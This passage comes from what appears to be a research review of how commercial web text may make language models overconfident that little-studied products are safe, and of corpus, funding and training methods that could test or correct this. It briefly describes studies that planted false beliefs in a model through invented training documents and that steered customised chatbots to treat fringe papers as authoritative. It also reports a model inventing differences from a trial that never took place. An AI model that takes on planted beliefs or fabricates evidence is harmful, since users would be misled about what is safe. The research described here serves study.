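Across all eight models, removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The differences between models were far larger, so how often a model abstained depended mostly on its general tendency to abstain, rather than on whether the correct answer was available. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never abstained, although only 29% of its answers were right. Igoe and colleagues found the same model underconfident, which is a good reason not to treat "confidence" as a single trait.

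The small average change is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. The questions covered obscure findings, and a model that doesn't know a finding can't notice that it is missing from the list. For such a model, abstaining is the honest response to both versions, but Wilcox and colleagues count it as an error when the right answer is available. Language models also wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic scientist reviewed them. Most importantly, every question had an answer in a published paper, so the test shows whether models admit their own ignorance, not whether they recognise that science has no answer.

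Prompting can make models much more likely to abstain when evidence is missing. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), researchers removed evidence from clinical questions so that the right response was to abstain. Models abstained 33% of the time with a standard prompt and 67% of the time with one that made them check whether the evidence was sufficient. Potentially harmful treatment advice also fell from 13% to 3%. But models identified what was missing in only 19% of cases, up from 8%. As the title suggests, the benefit depended on who judged the answers, and some models became less helpful.

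### From "no evidence of harm" to "safe"

No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether models turn "no evidence of harm" into "safe". The closest evidence is models' confusion between "uncertain effect" and "no difference" in MedEvidence. A model that made the same mistake about side effects would turn "we can't tell whether this causes more harm than a placebo" into "this causes no more harm than a placebo", which most people would take to mean it is safe.

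In a more alarming example, *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) replaced one of the treatments in a question about improving patients' health with sarin, a nerve agent. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini no studies and asked whether patients improved more, less or the same with sarin compared with advice on managing their own condition. Despite having no evidence, the model answered "the same" and described small differences between the groups in a trial that never took place. This is one answer from a small model, and the odd question may have encouraged it to go along with the premise.

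Researchers could easily build a direct test from EFSA's opinions by asking models identically worded questions about well-studied additives, such as acesulfame K, and unstudied ones, such as mica, and comparing how reassuring the answers are. Graders would also have to check whether the answers about mica include the fact that nobody has studied its safety.

### What scientists learn from conversation

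In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, the sociologist Harry Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne (2026) argue that models lack something that better reading would not give them. They start from an earlier study in which Collins sent physicists a paper that attacked the standard way of detecting gravitational waves. The paper, by a physics professor, looked sound, and one reader remarked, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." The physicists still decided not to pursue it.

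Collins compiled eight reasons for this from the physicists' replies and his own knowledge of the field. The physicists had never heard of the journal or the author, the author had achieved little, and the journal's contributors mostly cited one another. The paper was also written like a familiar kind of attack on relativity that physicists had long stopped taking seriously. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn this sort of judgement mainly by talking to colleagues in small, closed groups. Models learn from written text, so they should do worst on new research, which experts have talked about a lot but written little about.

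Collins and Thorne expect the written record to be enough on settled questions. They asked 18 models whether vaccines cause autism, and all 18 answered no.

Collins and Thorne also describe how a large body of text can lead a model to overlook a detail that changes the answer. In one example, someone told GPT-4o that a *dead* cat had gone into a box with a radioactive isotope and asked how likely it was to be alive a day later. The model's answer was 50%, the stock answer to Schrödinger's puzzle about a living cat. By analogy, a question about mica might get the stock answer about approved food additives. GPT-4o is an old model, though, and Collins and Thorne expect models to get such puzzles right once people have written about them.

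One objection is that most of the eight reasons leave traces in writing, since a model with a search tool can look up a journal, an author's publications and who cites whom. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might arrive at similar criteria this way by chance. They reply that physicists would not accept a statistical substitute for their judgement, because it would also exclude every radical new idea. That is a fair point about physics research, but a user who wants to know whether a product is safe seldom needs a radical new idea.

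Collins, Grote, Thorne and two colleagues (2026) tested the danger in *Large language models eroding science understanding*. They chose ten papers on gravitational waves and ten on the fine-structure constant, a number that describes the strength of electromagnetism. All 20 came from viXra, a website that hosts many papers outside mainstream physics. The team uploaded each set to its own customised version of ChatGPT 5.1, and two physicists marked the answers out of ten.

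On six questions about gravitational waves, the standard ChatGPT averaged 7.9 and the customised version 1.4. The customised version's answers included the claim that LIGO, the American detector, had picked up real signals that were not ripples in spacetime. The answers were fluent, and the authors who weren't physicists could not have spotted the errors without help.

However, the team had told the customised versions to treat the uploaded papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that led back to viXra. The experiment therefore shows that a model follows such instructions, but it can't show whether the model would have recognised the papers as fringe. The standard version's high marks even suggest that written text was enough for these questions. Collins and colleagues call their work a demonstration, and it succeeds as a warning about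 manipulation, since choosing the papers took only about ten hours per topic. To test the original argument, they would need to mix the same papers with mainstream ones, leave out the instructions, and see which papers the model relied on.

Another of their trials comes closer to that. They asked several models to write a paper on a supposed LIGO discovery of a neutron star of ten solar masses spiralling into a black hole of 1,000 solar masses. Only one or two noticed that no neutron star can be that heavy, and none noticed that LIGO could not have detected such a pair. But the prompt didn't ask for an opinion on the discovery, and the models might have noticed more if it had. Those in Pradhan and Goley's study were much better at finding impossible statistics when asked to look for them.

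The argument from conversation also applies to commercial text. The glyphosate review would have passed nearly all the physicists' checks, because it appeared in a recognised journal under the names of established scientists. The people who knew that Monsanto had apparently written it discussed it in private emails, which Collins and Thorne count as a continuation of conversation. Until a court case made those emails public, neither a language model nor most toxicologists could have learned about them by reading.

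## How can we find topics where text outruns evidence?

Researchers can search a training corpus for products with thousands of reassuring pages and hardly any studies, though they can't search for private emails. They can then ask a model trained on that corpus to rate its confidence that those products are safe. Nobody seems to have published such a search for product safety, though researchers have made most of the necessary measurements on other subjects.

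### Two regressions

The search needs four numbers for every topic. For a food additive, let *T* be the number of pages in the corpus that discuss it, *E* a measure of its evidence base, *S* the amount sold each year, and *C* the probability that the model assigns to "this is safe at the doses people eat".

If text follows commercial interest, then among additives with equally good evidence, those that sell more will have more pages. A regression, which finds the coefficients that fit the data most closely, can estimate how many more:

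log *T* = *a* + *b* log *S* + *c E* + error.

With logarithms to base 10, a *b* of 0.5 means ten times the sales go with about three times the pages. A *b* of zero means sales make no difference to the amount of text after accounting for evidence.

Another regression tests whether the model is more confident about additives that have more pages but no better evidence:

*C* = *d* + *f* log *T* + *g E* + error.

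Here *f* is the number of percentage points by which confidence rises for each tenfold increase in the number of pages. Sales can raise a model's confidence through the volume of text only if *b* and *f* are both positive.

The six chemicals below are invented. They form three pairs (U and V, W and X, Y and Z), and the two chemicals in each pair have the same number of independent studies.

| Invented chemical | Independent studies | Tonnes sold a year | Pages in corpus | Model's confidence in "safe" |
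|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0 | 100 | 100 | 55% |
| V | 0 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 65% |
| W | 5 | 100 | 200 | 66% |
| X | 5 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 80% |
| Y | 40 | 100 | 1,000 | 84% |
| Z | 40 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 90% |

In every pair, one chemical sells 100 times as much as the other, a difference of 2 on the logarithmic scale. The chemical that sells more has 10, 20 or 5 times as many pages, a difference of 1, 1.3 or 0.7. The page differences average 1, so *b* is 1/2 = 0.5.

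The model is also 10, 14 or 6 points more confident about the chemical that sells more. Giving each pair its own baseline, the best-fitting value of *f* is

(1 × 10 + 1.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 6) / (1² + 1.3² + 0.7²) ≈ 10.

So ten times as many pages go with about 10 more points of confidence. Someone who ignored how well each chemical had been studied and fitted a single line through all six would get 17 points, because the well-studied chemicals also tend to have more pages. Real data would be much messier, and three pairs would be far too few.

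The regressions describe averages, so finding particular topics takes another step. Researchers would predict each chemical's number of pages from its number of studies alone, then list the chemicals that have many more pages than predicted and about which the model is confident. V belongs on that list because it has no studies but ten times as many pages as U, and the model is more confident that V is safe than that U is.

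### Counting the pages

*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) indexed 46 terabytes of text from two training corpora and three web crawls from early 2025. Anyone can search the index through a web page. The system counts how often a short phrase appears in less than half a second, and it can also fetch the documents that contain the phrase.

However, it finds only exact matches. A search for "E 555" misses "E555" and "potassium aluminium silicate", while a search for "mica" also returns text about geology and car paint. Counting every name matters because *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's accuracy about something correlated more strongly with how often it appeared under all its names than under any one of them. Grandjean and colleagues avoided this problem by using registry numbers, but shops don't print those.

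Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) provide the closest precedent for a full count in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*. They used 16 large computers for a week to index all 7.4 trillion tokens of the public corpus behind the OLMo 3 models. After using GPT-4.1 to remove ambiguous names, they counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products.

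They also checked whether Wikipedia page views, which are much easier to collect, could replace the count. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.76 across the five types, but this average is inflated because the researchers used only the 200 rarest and 200 most common names of each type. Among the rare names alone, the correlation was 0.10. Little-studied additives are likely to be rare in the corpus too, so researchers would have to count pages in the corpus directly.

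A raw count also combines shop pages with journal articles. *SwaFlow* (2026) reports that the main part of the OLMo 3 corpus is about 76% web pages and 14% scientific PDFs, with Wikipedia at 0.04%. Researchers could sample 200 random pages for each additive and record who wrote them and whether they call the additive safe, harmful or untested. The margin of error on any share would be at most about 7 percentage points. They could then run the first regression on pages that call the additive safe, instead of all pages, to test for slant as well as volume.

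For commercial models, researchers would have to use an open corpus as a stand-in for their training data. Even for the open model OLMo 2, *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) counted phrases in a related corpus, Dolma 1.7, and describes its rates as approximate. European Union law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Under the official template, developers summarize the largest 10% of the web domains they scraped, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. AIAL, a research group in Ireland, assessed 80 of these summaries in *GPAI Training Transparency* and found vague and incomplete information. In August, the group's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* also reported that OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even a complete list of domains would not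 show how many pages on a shop's website mentioned mica.

Once a topic is on the list, a tracing tool can help show where the model's wording may have come from. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes one for OLMo models. In about 4.5 seconds, the tool finds the longest passages in an answer that also occur word for word in the model's 3.2 billion training documents, keeps the most unusual, and lists up to ten documents for each, usually with the web address. A user could see whether a phrase in an answer about edible glitter also appears on a glitter seller's page. The team warns that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. If the phrase appears on hundreds of pages, the tool shows only ten of them, chosen at random.

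### Measuring the evidence and the sales

Studies are easy to count, but counting them gives weak and strong studies equal weight. Regulators' opinions, where they exist, are a better measure of the evidence. EFSA's panels grade studies, and they look for toxicity data before reporting that none exist, as they did for mica. Regulators' lists of data gaps are therefore the best source of chemicals like U and V.

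Evidence maps, which sort the research on a subject into a grid, cover more topics. *PlasticHealthAware* maps meta-analyses on the health effects of five families of chemicals in plastics, including bisphenols and phthalates. An association gets the top grade if at least one meta-analysis finds statistically significant harm and all the others point in the same direction. A blank on a map of meta-analyses may mean only that nobody has pooled the studies. The top grades are for consistent harm, so they can't distinguish a chemical that good studies have found no harm from and one that few people have studied.

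Researchers could measure commercial interest by production tonnage, sales, or the number of products on the market, using sources like the database that listed 151 products containing E 555. None of these measures shows how much a company would lose if a study found harm, which may matter more. A cheap additive with an equally cheap substitute could sell in huge amounts without anyone having much reason to defend it.

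### Asking the model more than once

Asking a question in only one wording gives a poor measure of a model's confidence. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found many phrases that were associated with a model's confidence but hardly at all with its accuracy. Researchers should therefore use the same set of wordings to ask about every chemical, and average the results.

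Asking for comparisons may also help. Mozafari and colleagues had OLMo models judge how popular things were, either by scoring each from 0 to 1,000 or by choosing the more popular of two. The larger model's choices had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the text counts, compared with 0.75 for its scores. For the smaller model, the figures were 0.74 and 0.61. Popularity isn't safety, but the same method suits matched pairs. We could ask a model which of two additives has better evidence of safety, and for U and V the right answer would be "neither".

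A model can give consistent answers about things absent from its training data, so repeating a question is less informative than it looks. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly asked OLMo 2 models multiple-choice questions, some about material in their training data and others about events after that data ended. On the later events, the largest model was right only 44% of the time, yet it gave its most frequent answer to a question about 79% of the time on average.

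Ye and colleagues also asked the models to judge their own answers, and concluded that this works well for material the models had seen but fails for material they hadn't. Their table supports the second claim better than the first. On academic questions from the training data, the largest model's judgments were right for 84% of its answers, but 83% of those answers were correct, so approving every one would have been almost as accurate. On later events, its judgments were right about 54% of the time. The smallest model judged its answers more accurately on later events than on familiar material, apparently because it called nearly all its answers wrong.

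Models may also differ in what their stated percentages reflect. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* compared the influence of training examples about a question's subject with that of examples about stating confidence. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the subject examples had the greater influence 1.42 times as often as the confidence examples. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the ratio was 0.78. The method found examples by shared words, so it may have missed relevant ones with different wording. If the larger model takes its percentages mostly from general text about confidence, *f* could be close to zero for that model even though commercial text had changed its answers. Researchers should therefore grade the wording of the answers as well as record the percentage.

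### Who paid for the studies?

The evidence base includes only independent studies, so somebody has to find out who paid for each one. DeBono, Amar and colleagues (2025), in *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry in research*, tested InfluenceMapper, a program that could speed this up. It uses a version of GPT-4o mini further trained on 7,861 labelled papers. It reads a paper's funding statement, acknowledgements and declarations of interest, lists the organisations named there, and classifies each one's links to the study and to individual authors.

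The team ran the program on 2,046 studies that IARC had used in its reviews of whether benzene, cobalt and aspartame cause cancer. The studies covered people, animals and biological mechanisms. Two of the researchers then checked every industry link the program had reported.

| | Benzene | Cobalt | Aspartame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies that disclosed industry funding | 39 (8%) | 47 (4%) | 39 (6%) |
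| Studies that disclosed any link to industry | 75 (15%) | 78 (7%) | 84 (14%) |
| Reported funding links that were correct | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Reported research grants to authors that were correct | 83% | 59% | 54% |

The last two rows give the program's *precision*, the share of the links it reported that were real. The paper's abstract puts precision at 98% or more for all links between studies and companies. Funding links met that figure, but precision for companies that helped carry out a study was 92% for benzene and 89% for cobalt. The program was worse at linking money to particular authors. A separate tool that extracts text from PDFs failed to find the employer of about half the authors, so a company scientist who disclosed nothing else could go unnoticed.

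DeBono and colleagues did not measure how many links the program missed. A program that found 49 real funding links and missed another 49 would still have a precision of 100%. To measure the misses, people would have to read a random sample of the papers in which it found no links.

People also had to decide which organisations counted as industry. Language models did this badly because industry-funded bodies often have neutral names, such as the Benzene Health Research Consortium. The researchers built a list of 189 keywords and looked up unfamiliar names online. They identified 320 industry or industry-funded organisations and 1,442 universities and government bodies. The other 1,492, or 46%, had an uncertain connection to industry or could not be identified. *Assessment of transparency indicators across the biomedical literature* uses an older approach, which searches papers for set phrases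 such as "competing interests". This can show with little effort whether a paper has a disclosure, but someone still has to work out who the funder is.

### Why so few studies disclosed company money

A share of 4% to 8% is surprisingly low for three such commercially important substances. One possible reason is that scientists don't disclose all their ties. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) studied 295 articles in leading journals. Readers could find a tie to a technology company in 20% of the articles. When the team searched public records for funding, employment and joint papers from the previous three to five years, the share rose to 49%. Even that is probably too low, because when the team compared academic editors' CVs with public data, only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor appeared in the public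 data.

Multiplying InfluenceMapper's figures accordingly would be wrong. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted an author as having industry ties if they had recently written a paper with a company employee, which is a much looser test than who paid for the study. Social media companies also control the data that researchers need, so ties may be unusually common in that field. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that Meta lists more than a thousand people it has funded, while only 472 publications by independent academics acknowledge its funding. This suggests under-reporting, but it can't show how much because it compares people with papers.

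Companies may also have influenced papers that IARC did not use. IARC relied mostly on original research, so a review like the one on glyphosate would not normally be included. InfluenceMapper has a category for organisations that *wrote* a study, and it found none for any of the three substances. This is little evidence against ghostwriting, because ghostwriters try to stay out of the acknowledgements.

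Web text could overrepresent company-linked studies. In Bak-Coleman and colleagues' sample, papers with industry ties got about twice as much attention as others, counting citations, news stories, policy documents and Wikipedia. The cause is unclear, because access to company data may lead to more interesting papers. For example, if 6% of studies were company-funded and each generated twice as much text as an independent one, they would account for about 11% of the text about studies. Advertising and product pages, which InfluenceMapper doesn't analyze, would add more company text.

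The simplest explanation is that companies paid for few of these studies. DeBono and colleagues warn that a low share doesn't necessarily mean minor influence, because a few studies can be enough to make experts less certain that a substance causes cancer. That may be true, but their data don't test it. If the share really is low, most of the primary research on these substances is independent, and any commercial skew must come mainly from writing about that research. The result may not apply to less prominent substances, which perhaps only the manufacturer has a reason to test.

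### Should anyone sort studies by funder?

A lawyer's blog post, Schachtman Law's *IARC's Industry Sniffing Bots Are Coming for You* (2025), objects to this whole approach, arguing that readers should judge studies by their methods, data and reasoning, and that conflict-of-interest claims discredit honest scientists by association. It also describes a "white-hat bias", in which researchers distort evidence for a cause they consider good, for instance by under-citing studies that find no harm relative to those that do.

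The post's best point is that DeBono and colleagues did not look for the influence of law firms that sue manufacturers, or of the experts those firms pay, though both profit from findings of harm. The study counted expert testimony for defendants in benzene cases but describes no similar search for testimony on behalf of plaintiffs. An unbiased measure of commercial interest should include both sides. This would be fairly easy to fix, because InfluenceMapper extracts every organisation it finds and the restriction to industry came from the researchers' keyword list.

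The charge of guilt by association is only partly fair. DeBono and colleagues do begin by calling industry-funded research a threat to valid conclusions about cancer, before looking at any of the 2,046 studies. But they also stress that a link isn't necessarily a conflict of interest, and some of the links they found were only thanks to a company for laboratory materials. (The post also describes the papers they analysed as review articles, which is mostly wrong.)

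Researchers looking for skewed topics could run the regressions once with all the studies and again with only the independent ones, so they wouldn't have to discard any study because of its funder. If *b* and *f* hardly change, the dispute over company-funded research makes little difference to the result.

### What could cause a false alarm?

Dangerous substances attract study, so a large literature can be a sign of suspicion rather than safety. *Bibliometric Analysis of the Toxicity of Bisphenol A* counted 19 papers on the toxicity of this plastics chemical from 1991 to 2000, and 234 in 2021 alone. Output began to climb in 2010, the year Canada declared the chemical toxic, and the analysis suggests that this decision may have caused the increase. The prospect of regulation can also prompt companies to do research. DeBono and colleagues noticed many industry-linked papers on aspartame after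 2019, when advisers to IARC made it a priority for review. Researchers should therefore compare chemicals that face similar levels of suspicion, for example only those with the same regulatory status.

Popular products also attract both text and research. Comparing chemicals with the same number of studies partly solves this problem but can create another. Neither U nor V has any studies, although V sells 100 times as much. If scientists tend to study chemicals that are widely used or look dangerous, the lack of studies on V suggests that it never looked very dangerous. A model might then be right to be slightly more confident about V than about U, so a positive *f* would not prove that it was misled.

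The amount of text about something can also be a clue to facts about it. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in a training corpus. The correlation between mentions and land area was 0.62 on logarithmic scales, so a model that guesses the country mentioned more often is larger will often be right. Long-established additives may likewise have more pages written about them and be safer on average, because regulators have already removed some of the harmful ones. That might justify modestly more confidence that V is safe, but not telling a user that studies have shown it to be safe.

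Poor measurement of the evidence can also cause errors. Suppose that confidence depends only on the quality of the studies, and that well-studied chemicals also have more pages. If researchers measure quality badly, the regression will attribute some of the evidence's effect to the number of pages, and *f* will be above zero even though text has no effect. Unpublished company tests could cause this, because a regulator that has read them may call an additive safe on a page that ends up in the corpus, while the public record shows no studies. Researchers could check for this by repeating the analysis on additives whose full files a regulator has released.

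Even with good measurements, the regressions can show that confidence follows text, but not how much confidence is too much, because the safety questions about U and V, like those about mica, have no known answers to score against. Researchers can still score the model's estimates of what evidence exists. For example, if no one has published a long-term feeding study of V, a model that puts the chance of one at 80% is overconfident.

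Researchers could also wait for a regulator's verdict. EFSA's follow-up on the additive E 554 was still under way in July 2026, so researchers could now record several models' confidence that it is safe and compare that with the outcome. With enough such cases, they could calculate a Brier score. This would take years, though, and regulators might reach verdicts mainly on additives that companies have been willing to test.

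## What could be corrected in training?

With a list of topics that have more text than evidence, model developers could remove or reweight documents before training, label each one with its source, or reward the model for stating accurate probabilities. Researchers have tried versions of these methods for other purposes, mostly to make training cheaper or forecasts better. Nobody seems to have tested whether any of them lowers a model's confidence that a little-studied product is safe.

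### Deleting copies

Developers already delete many duplicate pages from a corpus, which ought to help when 140 web pages restate seven studies. The usual method is MinHash, and *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) describes a typical version. A program cuts each document into overlapping pieces of five characters. To measure how similar two documents are, it divides the number of pieces they share by the number of distinct pieces across the two. It groups documents whose similarity exceeds 0.8 and keeps one from each group.

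Comparing every pair of pages on the web would take too long, so the program summarises each page as 112 numbers, in 14 sets of eight. It compares two pages only if they agree on every number in at least one set. If their similarity is *s*, the chance of that is

1 − (1 − *s*^8)^14,

which is 92% for a similarity of 0.8 but only 5% for 0.5.

Rewording a sentence greatly lowers the similarity. Ignoring capitals, "mica is safe to eat" has 15 different pieces and "eating mica is harmless" has 19. They share four, so their similarity is 4/30, or 0.13. If the only change to the first sentence is an added full stop, the similarity is 15/16, or 0.94. The program would therefore delete a shop's copy of a manufacturer's leaflet but keep a blogger's rewrite of the leaflet.

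The rewrites may influence a model more than the copies do. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that supported a false claim, for instance that cakes bake at 450 °F. The documents included academic papers, news articles and textbooks. Training on this variety made the model apply the claim more widely than training on paraphrases of a single text did, for example when it wrote code for an oven. Light editing also does little to stop a model memorising a text. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites an earlier finding that near-copies add to memorisation at 0.8 times the rate of exact copies.

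To catch paraphrases, a program has to compare meanings. *DecomposeRL* (2026), which prepared claims for training a fact-checking model, first used MinHash and then turned each claim into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. It deleted claims whose embeddings were too close to that of a claim it had kept. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) applied the same two steps to web pages about manufacturing and removed about 80% of them. That figure probably includes repeated copies of the same pages as well as paraphrases, because the corpus combined many crawls of the web.

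Removing near-duplicates by comparing meanings can delete text that should be kept. Reports of seven independent studies that each found no harm have similar meanings, so an aggressive program could keep only one of them. It might also treat "mica is safe" and "nobody knows whether mica is safe" as near-duplicates, because both are about the safety of mica, and happen to keep the reassuring one.

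Developers sometimes have reason to repeat documents after removing duplicates. For the multilingual corpus in *FineWeb2* (2025), the team kept one document from each group of duplicates, recorded how many copies there had been, and used that number to help decide which documents to repeat. This improved the models trained on the corpus, even in languages where deleting duplicates had hardly helped. Widely copied text may well be better than average, but if shops have copied a claim about glitter, repeating it would restore the weight that the deletion had removed.

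### Weighting by study and by source

A developer can also mark copies without deleting them. *Institutional Books* (2026) describes a collection of digitised books with 1.39 billion paragraphs, in which the team labelled near-duplicates and generally left them in place so that users could decide what to do with them. A developer could do the same for studies by labelling each web page with the study it is based on, then giving each of the *n* pages about a study a weight of 1/*n*, so that the 140 pages would count as seven.

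Weights change the forecast that training rewards. In the earlier example, "safe" followed "Mica in food is" 90 times and "untested" followed it 10 times, so the best forecast for "safe" was 90%. If the 90 sentences all copied one press release and the 10 all reported EFSA's opinion, each group would have a total weight of one, and the best forecast for "safe" would fall to 50%.

The result depends on how the developer forms the groups. Suppose 30 sellers each wrote their own reassurance and each text appeared on three pages. Grouping by original text would give "safe" a weight of 30 against one for "untested", and the forecast would rise to 97%. Grouping by original *study* avoids this, because none of the sellers has a study and their pages could share a single group. But somebody, or more likely another model, would have to work out what every page is based on, which is difficult because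 shops rarely cite anything.

Developers could instead give less weight to text from anyone with an interest in the product. If sellers called a product "safe" on 900 pages and independent authors called it "untested" on 100, giving the sellers' pages a weight of 0.1 would lower the best forecast for "safe" from 90% to 47%. This also requires knowing who the interested parties are, and DeBono and colleagues could not classify 46% of the organisations they found in research papers. Some accurate text would lose weight too, since manufacturers are often the best source on what a product contains.

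Reweighting the training text can't supply a study that nobody has done. If sellers' text were given zero weight, a model could still learn about the lack of oral toxicity data on mica from EFSA's opinion. If the corpus didn't contain that opinion or anything similar, the model might answer from what it had learned about approved additives in general.

Training seems unlikely to correct these errors by itself. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* trained small models on equal numbers of correct and false solutions. The largest model in the main experiment gave the correct solutions 59% of the probability when the errors were random, but only 49%, or no preference, when a single false rule had produced all the errors. Two experiments tested whether this happens because models store correct solutions more compactly, and neither supported that explanation. Errors in reassuring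 product text are more like those produced by a single false rule than like random errors, because sellers who are wrong about safety are nearly always wrong in the same direction.

### Web addresses in front of documents

A person who reads that mica is harmless can check whether the page belongs to a regulator or a glitter shop. A model in ordinary training usually can't, because developers give it the text without the web address. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the website's address in front of every document for the first 90% of training. The model could read the address but wasn't trained to predict it. They left the addresses out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. Without this last stage, a model that saw addresses throughout training got 29% on science questions presented without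 addresses, compared with 43% for an ordinary model.

A model of 1.6 billion parameters trained on documents labelled with their addresses averaged 56.7% on ten tests after 160 billion tokens, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. The ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so the labels cut the data needed by a third. The team ran each experiment only once. After testing meaningless codes in place of the addresses, they concluded that the labels help mainly by showing the model which documents come from the same source.

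One of the ten tests, TruthfulQA, covers popular misconceptions, so it is the closest to the problem of commercial text. The score rose from 35.2% to 38.5%, but ordinary models trained on more data or on better-filtered data each reached 37.8%. Most of the gain was therefore possible without labels.

Gao and colleagues also put web addresses in front of questions. On a common-sense test, a trivia website's address raised the score from 54.7% to 60.9%, while the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6%. Someone could try the same with EFSA's address and a question about E 555. But an invented address for a quiz site also improved some scores, which suggests that the model responded partly to the words in the name. A company could exploit that by giving its website an impartial-sounding name.

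Later results are mixed. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained a similar model on 100 billion tokens and compared the effects of adding full addresses, scores for educational quality, and labels for topic and format. With addresses, the model needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on all 100 billion, while the quality scores and topic labels made no clear difference. Addresses improved results when the prompt included five worked examples (47.8% against 46.7% for ordinary training), but the gain almost disappeared without the examples (46.9% against 46.7%). Combining addresses with quality scores also removed the gain. Gao's version, which drops the labels at the end of training, did no better than ordinary training.

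*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the quality scores failed because they were too coarse. The earlier experiment had rounded them to whole numbers, which left only three levels. With scores at least ten times finer, the model again needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. Finer topic labels helped too. By analogy, a label that only separates companies from everyone else might teach a model very little. The quality scores would not protect against slant, because they estimate how educational a page is, and a clear explanation on a manufacturer's website could score well.

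Labels can also do harm. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained small models on sentences from invented grammars. Each sentence followed one of 32 sets of rules, and five labels in front of it could specify which. Half the training sentences had labels. They then tested whether the models could complete unlabelled sentences grammatically.

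| Symbols in the prompt | Trained without labels | Trained with three labels | Trained with all five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |

The models trained with three or five labels had apparently learned to depend on them, and could not work out from a few symbols which rules applied. "Is E 555 safe?" is also a short prompt, and a model that had always relied on addresses might be worse at judging what kind of text should follow. But the analogy is loose, and the models trained on real web pages showed no such collapse when the prompt had no worked examples.

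Source labels are now used beyond small experiments. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that the developers of this large model put the content type, language, domain and source in front of its training documents. *MAPLE* (2026) finds that labelling news articles with their origin gives a modest but consistent benefit on questions whose right answer varies by place, and suggests testing the type of source next. All these researchers measured how efficiently models learned, how well they scored on tasks, or how easily an address could steer them. None measured whether labelling a page as a seller's made a model give its claims less weight.

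### Learning which source to trust

A label can counter slant only if the model learns what the label implies about the text that follows. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024) that ordinary training can teach this. They gave 4,000 famous people meaningless aliases and continued training a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages.

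The first stage trained the model on definitions such as "*tag* xyz Cleopatra" and, in separate documents, questions and answers about xyz. The tag was one of two random strings. Definitions with the reliable tag agreed with the answers, so if xyz was defined as Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen. Definitions with the unreliable tag contradicted the answers. The second stage used new definitions with the same two tags but no questions or answers, so the tag was the only indication of which definitions were reliable.

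The model then answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 repetitions, and it was stronger in larger models. Puzzlingly, when asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did even better when the definition had a completely new tag than when it had the reliable one. It may have learned to discount the bad source more than to favour the good one.

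A manufacturer's website is usually accurate about a product's colour, particle size and melting point, and it may be slanted only about safety. In one version of their experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues made definitions with the reliable tag true 95% of the time and definitions with the unreliable tag false 95% of the time. The model absorbed the false definitions with the reliable tag more than the true ones with the unreliable tag, even though it had also trained on answers that contradicted the false definitions. If this carries over to real text, a website's accuracy about melting points would make a model more likely to accept its claims about safety.

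The false 5% of definitions in the experiment were random, so nothing about a definition showed that it was false. Commercial slant on a single subject is predictable, so a model could in principle learn to trust sellers except on safety. It would need plenty of training text that contradicted sellers on safety, and there is such text for glyphosate but hardly any for mica. The model might learn the exception from well-studied products and apply it to under-researched ones, which would be very useful, but nobody has tested this.

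"Reliable" in this experiment also means consistent with the rest of the training text. If 140 pages repeat a claim, both the claim and the website that first made it will look well supported to the model. The researchers warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead a model in this way.

Work since then has mostly tested how finished models treat sources. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the two-stage result as a model inferring a source's reliability from some documents and applying that inference to others. But *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that larger and newer models are better at telling true claims from false ones but no better at favouring reliable sources. The models changed their answers slightly more for popular sources than for reliable ones. When they had to rate each source first, their changes correlated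 fairly well with their own ratings (0.46) but hardly at all with the external measure of reliability (0.09). They evidently misjudged the sources, whereas some of the models Zhang and colleagues tested could name the better observer and still ignored the difference.

*Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026) offers the explanation that models never had to predict a source's reliability during training. The two-stage experiment suggests that they don't need to if documents carry labels and other documents show which labels deserve trust. Ordinary web text lacks these labels, but training with addresses supplies them, so combining the two methods is an obvious next experiment. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, makes a similar suggestion and adds that models seldom see several documents on one subject together during training.

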